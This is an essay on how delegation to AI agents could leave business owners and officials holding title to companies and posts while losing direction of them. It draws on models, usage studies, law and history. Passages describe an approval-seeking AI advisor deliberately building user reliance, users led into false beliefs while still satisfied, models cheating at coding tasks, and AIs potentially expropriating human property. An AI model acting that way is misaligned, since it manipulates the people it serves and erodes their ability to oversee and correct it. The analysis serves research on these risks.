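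Park tested this by giving models 20 business decisions, each between two options and involving matters such as physical safety, honesty or autonomy, and by asking them to rank the groups affected by a decision. The models were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, with Llama tested both before and after alignment training. The training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. It also changed which groups Llama favoured, but did not make it neutral between them. The commercial models were at least about as rigid as the trained Llama, but Park had no untrained versions of them to compare, so the evidence that training caused their rigidity is indirect.

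Where such a limit binds, d is 0 for the owner and every other customer, however loyal the system is otherwise. Most people would be glad if the system refused to falsify drivers' hours, even though this lowers the direction of an owner who would like to cheat. Park notes a trade-off between safety and flexibility, since tighter limits on harmful recommendations also rule out some legitimate ones. An owner who runs and trains her own model could set the limits herself, but most small companies can't afford to.

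### Losing the skill to judge

Even without such limits, Marta may be unable to tell whether a plan is what she wanted. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it and give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

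Delegation may make this worse over time, because people lose skills they don't use. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces the same kind of task again and again. Her skill θ lies between 0 and 1, and she hands a fraction p of the tasks to an AI with skill θₐ. She improves on the tasks she does herself and gets rusty through those she doesn't. She also delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does, and less whenever it does worse:

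dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here Δ sets how strongly skill decays without use, κ sets how quickly she changes her habits, and the squared terms are the average losses from her work and the AI's.

Only two outcomes are stable. She ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything. A person who starts exactly as skilled as the AI is on the dividing line between them if she delegates a fraction

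p = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − (1 − Δ)θₐ)

With θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this threshold is one third. If she starts by delegating 30% of her tasks, she becomes an expert, but if she starts at 40%, she loses her skill entirely. If she and the AI both have a skill of 0.9, delegating just over 5% is enough to make her dependent. Anyone less skilled than the AI has to delegate even less to avoid dependence.

An owner who relies on the AI has no reason to notice in time that it is holding back her own skill. If she starts out less skilled than the AI, using it may improve her results at first. But without it she would have kept improving until she overtook it, and after that point she is worse off for having used it. In the model, a better AI makes the early gains last longer and also makes her more likely to end up with no skill.

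These results assume that performance determines how much the owner delegates. If she instead fixes the share of tasks she delegates, p, in advance, her skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) and never collapses. With Δ = 2, an owner who always delegates a fifth of her tasks keeps two thirds of her full skill. An owner worried about losing her skill could therefore reserve some decisions for herself, even if the AI would make them better.

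Huang and Vishnoi haven't fitted the model to data on people. They cite experiments in writing, programming and mathematics in which people did better work with AI, but remembered less of it or did worse once the help was gone. Their most worrying result, that people end up performing worse, assumes that a person without AI improves until she performs as well as possible, so she always overtakes the AI eventually. That is hard to believe for many tasks. If Marta could never plan routes as well as her system however long she practised, she would still lose the skill, but the results wouldn't suffer.

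She also doesn't need every skill to stay in charge. Drivers who can't read a map still choose where they are going. But she does need to be able to recognise a company that isn't the one she wanted, which means knowing the business well enough to ask why the depot's costs have doubled. As long as the agent is faithful, losing this skill doesn't change her d. But she can no longer tell whether the agent is faithful, so if a later update lowered d, she could fail to notice for years.

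### Advice that changes what she wants

Marta's system offered her three countries to expand into because she had been talking about growth abroad. Suppose she got that idea from the system, and there is a 90% chance that she will want to expand if it recommends expansion and a 10% chance if it recommends staying at home. Her d over the expansion can still be 1, since the company does whatever she wants. But the advice changes the chance that she wants to expand by 80 percentage points. The definition of d holds the information that reaches her fixed, so d can't measure this influence.

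Not all such influence is a loss. If the system tells her that the depot will flood every other winter, she ought to change her mind, and an adviser who kept quiet to leave her wishes untouched would be a bad one. It is harder to judge cases where she would object if she knew why the system gave her that advice rather than other advice.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can do nothing but advise. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance changes from one round to the next:

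ε (next round) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much the message encourages reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. The AI's reward is her approval, which rises with ε because someone who already defers to an adviser questions the answers less. In each round the AI can give the most helpful answer, or one that is slightly less helpful and builds reliance.

In Oberman's example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 now. It also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round, and the AI values each round 5% less than the one before. A message sent in the first round adds about 0.097 over the rest of a 15-round session and 0.102 over the rest of a 16-round session, so it is worth sending only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds. If the relationship has no end and reliance never fades, the AI's best policy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until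 she follows its advice about 47% of the time, and then give helpful answers forever.

A safety test at launch would miss this, because no single message does much harm and reliance starts low. A fixed ceiling on ε limits how much of the owner's control the AI can take in future. Wiping both the AI's memory and the reliance it has built, if done often enough, removes the incentive to build more. Neither measure undoes what the AI has already steered her into.

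The model is less of a threat to the objection than it first appears, because its adviser works for approval and so isn't faithful. A faithful adviser would have no reason to build reliance for its own sake. Oberman also leaves out changes in what the person wants, and assumes that she either obeys the advice or ignores it, never using it to make a better plan of her own. One result does apply to faithful agents. Oberman measures the person's power by what she could still secure if the adviser did its worst, and credits actual helpfulness separately. Marta might follow excellent advice for twenty years and get everything she wants, while what she could secure against a bad adviser falls close to nothing. She would discover the extent of her dependence if the supplier replaced her system with a less faithful one.

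### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how often AI advice leads people astray. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

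A conversation seldom reveals someone's real values, so they mainly looked for conditions in which such a distortion could occur. They counted actual distortion only when the conversation showed signs of it, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
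| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

In this sample, 0.018% is about 270 conversations. In some of them, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and then felt that someone else had been speaking. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about personal subjects. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of the total.

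In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of positive ratings than average, which fits Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance. Ratings were lower than average where people showed signs of having acted against their values, but higher where they had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Such potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the model, the users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

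However, raw ratings aren't the only thing that shapes a model. Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model, a program that scores answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowerment. The proportion of disempowering answers hardly changed.

These rates are rough estimates. The study covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses people who later regretted a decision and never told Claude. The classifiers were also Claude models, although more than 95% of their ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

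The study is at most suggestive about owners, because it covers people who chat with an assistant, most of whom have not handed it a company. It also counts handing over decisions that involve one's values as potential for distorted action, which is what people who raise the faithful-agent objection recommend. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest. The figures on beliefs about reality are stronger evidence against the objection. People can hold a false picture of their situation, with an AI's help, and still be pleased with the AI. An owner who sees her company only through her system's reports would be at least as easy to mislead, even if the system were only trying to please her.

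### Owners who want nothing but growth

Suppose none of this goes wrong, and every owner has an agent that understands her wishes perfectly. Competition still favours some wishes over others. One owner asks her AI to make the company as powerful as it can. Another asks for the same, on condition that she stays in charge. If only the more powerful company can survive, and the second owner's condition makes her company even slightly less powerful, the first owner's company will survive.

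An owner with a faithful agent can stay in charge without giving up much growth. The AI can pursue growth in the same way for an owner who delegates fully and one who directs, and spend a little effort keeping the second informed and able to change its instructions. An owner gives up more growth by having other goals than by staying in charge. Suppose half of all hauliers' capital belongs to owners who want only growth, and the other half to owners who also want a regional company, which lowers their annual growth rate by 2 percentage points. After 50 years the second group holds 27% of the capital.

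But every one of these owners has directed her company throughout. The owners who wanted growth got it, and they would have got depots if they had wanted them. The directed share is still 100%, so competition among owners with faithful agents doesn't lead to the conclusion of the four premises. Instead, most capital ends up doing much the same thing because the people who wanted something else own less of it. Someone who worries about small towns may find this just as bad, but requiring owners to review their AI's decisions wouldn't help.

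When owners who have postponed their choices start to spend, they fall behind those who are still waiting. Suppose Marta has told her system to gain influence now and let her decide later. If she cares about her share of the total, she may never find a good time to start spending, and her d over the company stays at 0 the whole time. If she only wants enough money for a rail terminal, she can stop waiting once she has it.

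Sharma and colleagues suggest that competition could also lower the quality of delegation. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams produce work faster than humans alone, they could win even if the work reflects their members' values less well. More and more work would then express values that nobody in the team holds. Perfectly faithful agents would prevent this, but a slightly unfaithful agent that was much faster might keep all its customers.

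### When one instruction is enough

Premise 3 is false as a general claim. An owner can stop reviewing decisions altogether and still direct her company, if her system acts on what she wants and would find out if that changed. Similarly, a passenger who gives a taxi driver an address and then says nothing is still directing the taxi, because the driver would turn round if she asked.

So an owner can set a goal once and stay in charge if they would notice a reason to change it and say so in time, and if the system would then behave differently. This is most likely to work for wishes that are definite and slow to change, such as a ban on live animals.

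| What the owner does | Direction she keeps |
|---|---|
| States her aims, hears about major changes beforehand and updates her aims when she changes her mind | High where she has a view and the supplier's limits allow it |
| States her aims once and never reconsiders them | Little over what she wants now, even if the system still obeys |
| Asks for growth and leaves the choice of purpose for later | None over the company for now, perhaps a great deal over the proceeds |
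| Lets the system pursue what it predicts she would want after reflection | None over matters where her present wishes differ from the prediction |
| Approves whatever the system recommends | As much as her wishes shape the recommendations |

Daniel doesn't meet the conditions. He learns of each change of business too late, and he has never told the system anything that would lead it to ask him first. A more faithful system alone wouldn't put him back in charge, because his wishes still wouldn't reach it in time. He could change that without reviewing contracts, by writing a page about what sort of company he wants and asking the system to tell him before it carries out any plan to leave the region or enter a new trade. If he then read those notices and sometimes replied, he would be running his company much as Marta does, though he would spend less time in meetings.

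## Whether ownership lasts after direction is gone

Daniel hasn't directed his company for years, but he would still get the money if someone bought it. Premise 4 is that owners like him will keep legal title to capital whose use they no longer influence. Critics expect these owners to lose their property too, gradually or all at once.

### Why title might last

Courts protect an owner's title whether or not she pays attention to what she owns. A child with a trust fund and a saver in an index fund both keep their wealth without deciding anything about it. The law makes exceptions for extreme neglect. American states take custody of shares when the owner has been out of contact for, usually, three to five years, but the owner can still claim the shares or their value afterward.

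AI systems also can't own property under present law. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that in the United States they are not legal persons with rights and duties of their own. In AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview, the law professor Peter Salib points out that they are themselves property, belonging to their owners or the companies that make them. If Daniel's system earns €1 million, the money belongs to his company, which he owns.

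Four states have banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and, more recently, Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. AI Frontiers notes that the bans change little for now, because AI systems had no such rights before. The bans mainly stop judges from recognising any.

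As introduced, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. For Daniel's system, that could be either Daniel or his supplier.

The Ohio bill would also stop AI systems from serving as directors or managers of companies. Daniel could probably comply by remaining the director and signing whatever his system decided. He might have more trouble with another clause, which would require owners to keep "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI whose recommendations could affect people's welfare, property or safety. That clause concerns whether owners direct their AI, while the ban on AI holding title only ensures that premise 4 holds.

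### Proposals to change who can own

Delaware, where 68% of Fortune 500 companies were incorporated in 2022, is considering a new kind of company that an AI would run. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes an entity that could sign contracts, own property and be sued. According to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the company would need no directors, managers or employees, but it would need a member, who could be a person or another company. The member would put up the capital and own the company through something like a shareholder's stake, while the AI would manage the company's property.

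The Delaware draft would fit Daniel's way of running his business. It would limit his losses to what he had invested, unless he left the company short of capital or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. Legislators could consider the draft in January 2027, and if enacted, the law would expire after three years unless they extended it.

WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that legal scholars worry about who would be held responsible for harm done by such a company. Claudio Zucca adds an economic worry in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business into many, each with too little money to pay for the damage it might do. If Zucca is right, owners would have a strong reason to keep their companies but stay out of the decisions.

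A bill in Argentina might let people keep formal control of companies they don't own. Lopušek writes in *Neľudská osoba*, a Slovak blog post, that President Javier Milei sent Congress a proposal in May 2026 for AI-run companies that could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any, though they would still need a human administrator. If his account is accurate, people's share of ownership would fall as companies without human shareholders grew.

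Some scholars want AI systems to own property directly. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, proposes giving advanced AIs basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property. An AI with assets has something to lose, so courts could punish it. Salib thinks the current law, which treats AIs only as property, makes a catastrophe more likely. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* similarly argues that AIs with property would have a stake in the legal system and less reason to rebel. Companies that trained such AIs would have to persuade them to hand over part of their wages to cover the costs.

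These proposals replace one threat to premise 4 with another. If they worked, AIs would be less likely to seize people's property but would accumulate their own, so the human share would shrink lawfully. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, consider personhood for frontier AI systems both unjustified and disastrous. They recommend, among other things, control by natural persons, which would protect direction as well as ownership.

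### How an owner's share could leak away

In an essay published in January 2025, Beren Millidge argued that people could lose most of their share of capital peacefully, even if they owned all of it when AI took over the economy. He compared them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned nearly all the capital of its time and faded over the next 100 to 200 years. He gave five reasons:

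1. Growth creates new kinds of capital, as it once created factories and railways, and people who own the old kinds may be slow to switch.
2. Owners can't protect themselves by buying a little of everything. No fund covers every start-up, and the fastest-growing businesses often need little outside money.
3. Owners who supply capital to AI agents can't tell exactly how much each agent would pay for it. They therefore charge some agents less than they could, and those agents build up savings.
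4. Even a small leak to newcomers compounds, because the newcomers' capital grows too.
5. Investors have little control over the people or systems that run their companies, which know more and pay closer attention.

The fourth reason is that small losses compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their remaining share in every round of investment, they have about half of their original share left after 69 rounds (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). That takes 69 years if a round lasts a year, and less than six years if it lasts a month.

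The result depends on what passes to newcomers. Suppose the original owners keep all their existing capital and lose only a fraction ℓ of its growth to newcomers. If all capital grows at a rate r, the original owners' capital grows at (1 − ℓ)r. By the time total capital has grown G-fold, their share of it has fallen to G^(−ℓ). Their share reaches one half when G = 2^(1/ℓ).

| Growth that leaks to newcomers | How much total capital grows before the owners' share halves |
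|---|---|
| 1% | About 10³⁰-fold |
| 10% | 1,024-fold |
| 20% | 32-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold |

So a 1% leak from growth would hardly matter, but Millidge thinks today's incumbents probably capture less than half of the value that growth creates. With a 50% leak, their share would halve in about 47 years if capital grew by 3% a year, and in just over five years if it grew by 30%. Total capital would have quadrupled by then, so they would be twice as rich even with half the share. Millidge expects people to live well, perhaps better than ever, while their influence over the economy shrinks.

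But Millidge's first two reasons concern today's owners, while premise 4 is about people as a whole. If a 25-year-old founder captures half of the growth that would have gone to old fortunes, the human share stays the same. It falls only if value goes to something other than a person. Millidge assumes that AI agents will trade on their own account and keep what they earn. Under present law, an AI's earnings belong to whoever owns the AI, so this would require a change in the law or a way around it.

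His fifth reason fits the four premises well. He suggests that people may pass the practical point of no return long before they lose legal ownership.

### Companies that own themselves

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined one way round the law. A battery company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs the business. An investment fund run by an algorithm then buys the company. The company sells its batteries to other automated companies for trucks that carry materials between automated factories. An economy made up entirely of such companies could keep growing without serving anybody.

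Alexander doubted his own story because people have to pay for the first company. Even if that company buys others, and those buy more, the chain of ownership should lead back to people, whom he called the "stockholders of last resort". He wasn't sure this reasoning was right, and thought people could drop out of the chain by accident, or if a philanthropist set up an automated charity to pursue some goal for its own sake.

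Companies can also own each other. Suppose two haulage companies each own 90% of the other's shares, and people own the remaining 10% of each. All the profit still reaches people eventually, because the companies keep distributing what they receive from each other until the outside shareholders have it all. But the companies cast 90% of each other's votes, so if the same AI runs both, people ultimately own everything but can't outvote it. If each company then buys out its last outside shareholders, no person is entitled to anything, and the two companies together own themselves. Company law usually prevents cross-ownership this extensive. In Britain a subsidiary can't own shares in its parent, and in Delaware it can't vote them.

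Shawn Bayern proposed a simpler route in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A person founds a limited liability company, signs an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. In many states, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, so the arrangement may not last long.

Neglect might have the same effect as a deliberate plan. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes an automated newsletter that gathers articles, sends them to subscribers, takes payment and pays its own bills. If someone lost the record of who owned it, it would keep running as before. A tax office would struggle to tax a business with no known owner, so it could charge less than its competitors and take their customers. Ownerless capital would then tend to grow faster than capital that people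 own, whether or not they direct it.

Fagan thinks ordinary property law can deal with an AI in the cloud whose owner nobody can trace. The first person to gain access and take custody should own it, and governments could offer bounties where claiming it wouldn't otherwise be worth the trouble. These rules would return the property to people, though not to those who lost it. The cases are hypothetical, but they give careless owners a reason to keep good records. Daniel can keep his company without directing it, but somebody has to know that he owns it.

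### Whether AIs would respect human titles

All these routes assume that anyone able to take the property will obey the law instead. People began arguing about that assumption in early 2026, after Trammell and Patel described a world in which savers' fortunes grow for generations. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz called it one of several unstated premises that were unlikely to hold. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared human property titles in a world of superintelligent AI to an index card with "I OWN YOU" written in crayon and waved at the sea. Kulveit joked that people who stop believing their labour will always be valuable start believing that their shares always will be.

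Mowshowitz also argued that people lose out whether or not the law lets AIs own property. If it doesn't, AIs will find it hard to trade, and the property system may stop working. If it does, AIs will end up with nearly all the capital, because they invest better. The AIs might then agree to take what people had left while respecting each other's property. He thinks this has often happened to groups that were rich but had no other power.

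The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen (2026), in *on owning galaxies*, gave the example of the Aztecs, who had a lot of gold but weaker weapons than the Spanish. He added that a much more intelligent AI wouldn't even need to break the law, because it could find a way to get people to sign over their property.

Assadi answers that anyone who helps make expropriation normal has to fear being the next victim. AXRP's *48* (2026) discusses how far this argument depends on continued progress. An AI that expects to be obsolete in a few years has more reason to protect the property of the obsolete than one that doesn't.

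A commenter under Lermen's post supported the same conclusion with a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith. Suppose two equally strong parties meet over property worth 4, and each is equally likely to be its owner. If both respect ownership, each gets 2 on average. If one of them always fights instead, he still keeps his 4 when he is the owner. When he isn't, he wins half the time, and losing costs him 10, so an attack brings him 2 − 5 = −3 on average. Across both cases he averages 0.5, less than the 2 he would get by respecting ownership. With equally strong parties, the custom of respecting ownership survives as long as losing a fight costs more than the property is worth.

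But if the attacker wins 99% of the time, an attack is worth about 3.9, and he does much better by ignoring other people's titles. The commenter thinks powerful AIs might still hold back, because robbing people would damage a custom that AIs needed among themselves. Lermen expects them to have a custom that doesn't include people. There are historical examples of this, such as the European settlers in North America who kept careful land registers for one another while they took land from its inhabitants. Assadi's argument therefore requires AIs not only to value property but also to regard an attack on people's property as a threat to their own.

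Alexander argued in the comments that ownership could last for a different reason. AI companies already train their models to follow a published specification, which includes obeying the law. If that training succeeds, and nobody has time to redesign society during a fast transition, money and property could survive simply because powerful people are used to them. Another commenter replied that today's models don't follow their specifications reliably, since they cheat at programming tasks.

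Alexander comes close to the conclusion of the four premises in his reply to a further objection. He quotes a scenario he considers possible, in which investors become billionaires and trillionaires but always rank below the few people who control the AIs. Everyone keeps their shares, but owning shares no longer gives anyone influence over what matters most.

Much of this dispute is about whether AIs will be faithful. The four premises assume for the sake of argument that they are, and a faithful agent wouldn't rob its owner. But the owner could still lose property to other people, such as a government or the developer of an AI that runs thousands of companies, and their own AIs might faithfully help them take it.

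### Three historical cases

In Japan, emperors kept their title from the 1190s to 1868 while military rulers, the shoguns, governed for most of that time. The emperor appointed the shogun, so a shogun who abolished the throne would have weakened his own claim to rule. The emperors also claimed descent from the sun goddess, which no general could copy. But the title protected little else. Warriors took over most of the court's estates, and when Go-Kashiwabara became emperor in 1500, he waited 21 years for his enthronement ceremony because the court couldn't afford it. Similarly, Daniel might stay on the share register after the dividends had stopped.

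The Delaware draft would give owners something like the emperor's protection, because an AI-run company couldn't exist without a member. But it would protect the role better than the person holding it. Unlike the emperor, who had to come from the one imperial family, a company's member can be anyone, so an AI could look for somebody who asked for less than Daniel.

The Merovingian kings of the Franks also lost power to their stewards, known as mayors of the palace, who dominated the kingdom by the late seventh century. In the 650s one mayor, Grimoald, had already put his own son on the throne, which cost him his life. A century later Pepin the Short found better support. He asked Pope Zachary whether it was right that the Frankish kings had no real power, and the pope answered that the man who had the power should be king. In 751 Pepin took the crown and sent the last Merovingian, Childeric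 III, to a monastery. (Most of what we know comes from writers loyal to Pepin's family, who had every reason to make the old kings look useless.)

The Merovingians kept their title until the pope could make a mayor's rule legitimate. If a legislature let AIs own companies, human owners might lose theirs in a similar way. But Pepin, the mayor who replaced the Merovingians, wanted the crown for himself, whereas a faithful agent wouldn't want Daniel's shares. The comparison better fits a human successor, such as an AI supplier that already runs the company and would like to own it.

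British landowners during industrialisation are Millidge's strongest case. Thomas Piketty estimates in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) that farmland made up more than half of Britain's national wealth around 1700 and less than a tenth by 1910. This happened without a revolution, as factories, railways, houses and foreign investments grew much faster and cheap American grain pushed rents down from the 1870s. Parliament also taxed large inheritances more heavily from 1894. Landowners who had coal or London property did far better than those who had only farmland.

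Family settlements, a kind of trust, kept many estates together by stopping heirs from selling. This protected the title but made it harder to move money out of land, until a law of 1882 let heirs sell. If AI creates new kinds of capital, trusts that tie up a fortune for generations could make it similarly hard to move money into that capital.

Many of the landowners ran their estates closely and still lost ground, so they didn't decline because they had stopped directing. The industrialists who overtook them were also people, so the human share didn't change. This history shows that a class of owners can become insignificant while keeping title to all its property, but it doesn't show whether AIs would be the next class to rise.

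### Stable ownership, dilution and expropriation

These cases point to three different ways in which ownership without direction could turn out.

| Outcome | Human share | What would bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Stable ownership without direction | Holds | The law keeps title with people, and whoever could take it obeys the law or needs them as owners |
| Slow dilution | Falls over years or decades | AIs or ownerless companies keep part of what they earn |
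| Sudden expropriation | Drops at once | Someone can take the property and no longer needs the owners' title |

The argument depends on stable ownership, because its conclusion is that the share people own holds steady or grows while the share they direct shrinks. Dilution or expropriation would make both shares fall. The conclusion would then be false, but only because people had lost ownership as well as control.

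Dilution is easier to notice than the risk of expropriation. Suppose one group of owners loses 1% of its share every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. After 30 years, each group's expected share is 74% of what it started with. The first group has watched its share shrink and could have asked for a change in the law. The second has either its whole share or nothing, and if it still has its share, it has seen no warning.

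Present law favours stable ownership, and the state bans on AI personhood strengthen it. None of the critics has shown that ownership must end within a particular time, but their arguments are a good reason not to treat it as permanent, especially if AIs become far more powerful than the institutions that protect property. Past rulers who lost control kept their titles for very different lengths of time. The Merovingians kept their crown for about 60 years after the mayors of the palace became dominant, and Japan's emperors kept theirs through nearly 700 years of rule by shoguns.

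Even if stable ownership is only a stage before dilution or expropriation, the four premises describe that stage correctly. But the human share would then give little warning, since it could stay at 100% until shortly before people lost their property.

The stage also gives owners time, since Daniel can go back to making the decisions himself as long as he holds the shares. But the longer he waits, the more he depends on his system to tell him whether he is losing anything. If it recommended that he exchange his shares for a guaranteed income, he might well agree.

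## Public officials and the rules that keep decisions with people

An owner whose capital grows faster ends up with more of it without anybody choosing him, whereas somebody has to choose an official. If a benefits officer lets AI decide her claims and clears twice as many as a colleague, she still has one post, on terms set by law, and she can't leave it to her children. Officials who delegate fully will therefore replace those who decide for themselves only if they win more elections or promotions, if budgets favour delegation, or if their agencies and states get ahead of rival ones.

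### How strongly each route rewards delegation

Elections are probably the weakest route to full delegation. Suppose mayors who delegate fully issue permits faster and win re-election 70% of the time, compared with 60% for mayors who direct. If half of all newly elected mayors delegate, the delegating share settles at 57%. It keeps rising only if new mayors copy those in office. If they delegate in the same proportion as sitting mayors, the share climbs from 50% to 90% in about 22 elections, or nearly ninety years of four-year terms. The assumed lead of ten percentage points is also generous, since few voters choose a mayor by how fast permits arrive.

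Accepting whatever the AI proposes helps an officer win promotion if her superiors count the claims she closes, but perhaps not if they count the appeals she loses. Delegation can do worse even when superiors measure speed. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either a manager or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned them. Suggesting a completion date for each case raised the share by about 4 points. A promotion board that valued punctuality would have preferred managers who kept assigning cases themselves.

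Fear of blame may lead officials to delegate to AI even where doing so doesn't improve results. An officer who overrules the AI and lets a fraud through is on record as having made the mistake, while one who lets a fraud through on the AI's recommendation can cite that recommendation in her defense.

Budget cuts can reduce officials' control over decisions faster, because nobody in the agency has to agree to them. If 20 officers each work eight hours a day and together decide 1,000 claims, they have 9.6 minutes per claim. If the finance ministry keeps only five of them because AI now drafts every decision, that falls to 2.4 minutes, and the officers will probably approve many drafts unread even if they don't want to. The agency itself has less reason than a company to propose such cuts, since it often has to return the savings.

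In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) expects institutions to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. Officials would keep their formal authority but lose the skill to contest AI recommendations. In Sahoo's simulations, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if people have ways to contest decisions. These time spans are illustrative because the simulations use no data from real institutions.

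Agencies also compete for work, and states compete for companies that can move abroad. A country that approves a factory in a week may collect taxes that a slower country loses. Competition between states is the closest match to the argument about owners, because a richer state can invest more and grow further. But hearings, appeals and staff shortages cause much of the delay in permits, and a government can reduce that delay without letting AI decide. The competitive pressure to delegate fully is strongest in war, where a state that decides slowly can lose far more than tax revenue.

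### How often officials depart from AI advice

Officials use AI to write. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for traces of AI writing in ten series of public documents from American and Chinese government-related sources. They found almost none in 2021 and statistically significant signs in four of the ten series by 2026. Whoever drafts a report influences the person who reads it, but these traces can't show who made the decision.

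Most of the evidence on decisions concerns simpler software that predicts a risk. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, which is far from full delegation. Several studies from 2025 also found that people often override such recommendations.

Agreement with a tool doesn't measure its influence, though, because a judge who agrees with it in 70% of cases would have decided many of them the same way without it. In a 2019 laboratory study that the review covers, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

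Overruling an algorithm's advice does not necessarily improve the decision. In a 2023 working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the rest did better. Most of the overrides by the judges who did worse were no better than random. *Man and machine* reports similar results from a newer study of 62 judges, in which the better judges seemed to pick out what was relevant in information the algorithm lacked. If judges kept their posts by being accurate, selection would favour most of them delegating and a few directing. But an elected judge is more likely to lose her post over one notorious release than over her average accuracy.

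Caseworkers use predictions selectively too. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues read transcripts of child welfare workers discussing their cases. The workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (2026), Arni and Körtner report an experiment in which caseworkers received forecasts of how long each jobseeker would be unemployed. The forecasts were meant to shift effort towards people at risk of long unemployment. They changed the caseworkers' beliefs and behaviour, but not as intended.

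Even a perfect forecast of who will stay unemployed may not settle who should get a place on a training programme. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, points out that the people most at risk may not be the ones the programme would help most. An agency that gives places to those most at risk has put need ahead of effect, and a caseworker who departs from its list may be choosing a different purpose for the programme.

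None of these studies covers an official who has stopped reviewing a modern AI agent's work. Unlike a risk score, today's systems can explain their recommendations and answer objections, so officials may depart from those recommendations less often.

### What Albania's AI minister can do

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI assistant on the government's website, and promised public tenders free of corruption. But DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the official cabinet list didn't include Diella. A decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, meaning human beings.

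A year later, Diella's part in tenders was still unclear, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and staff had only just finished writing its technical specifications. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated announcement by the Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni. He promised that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

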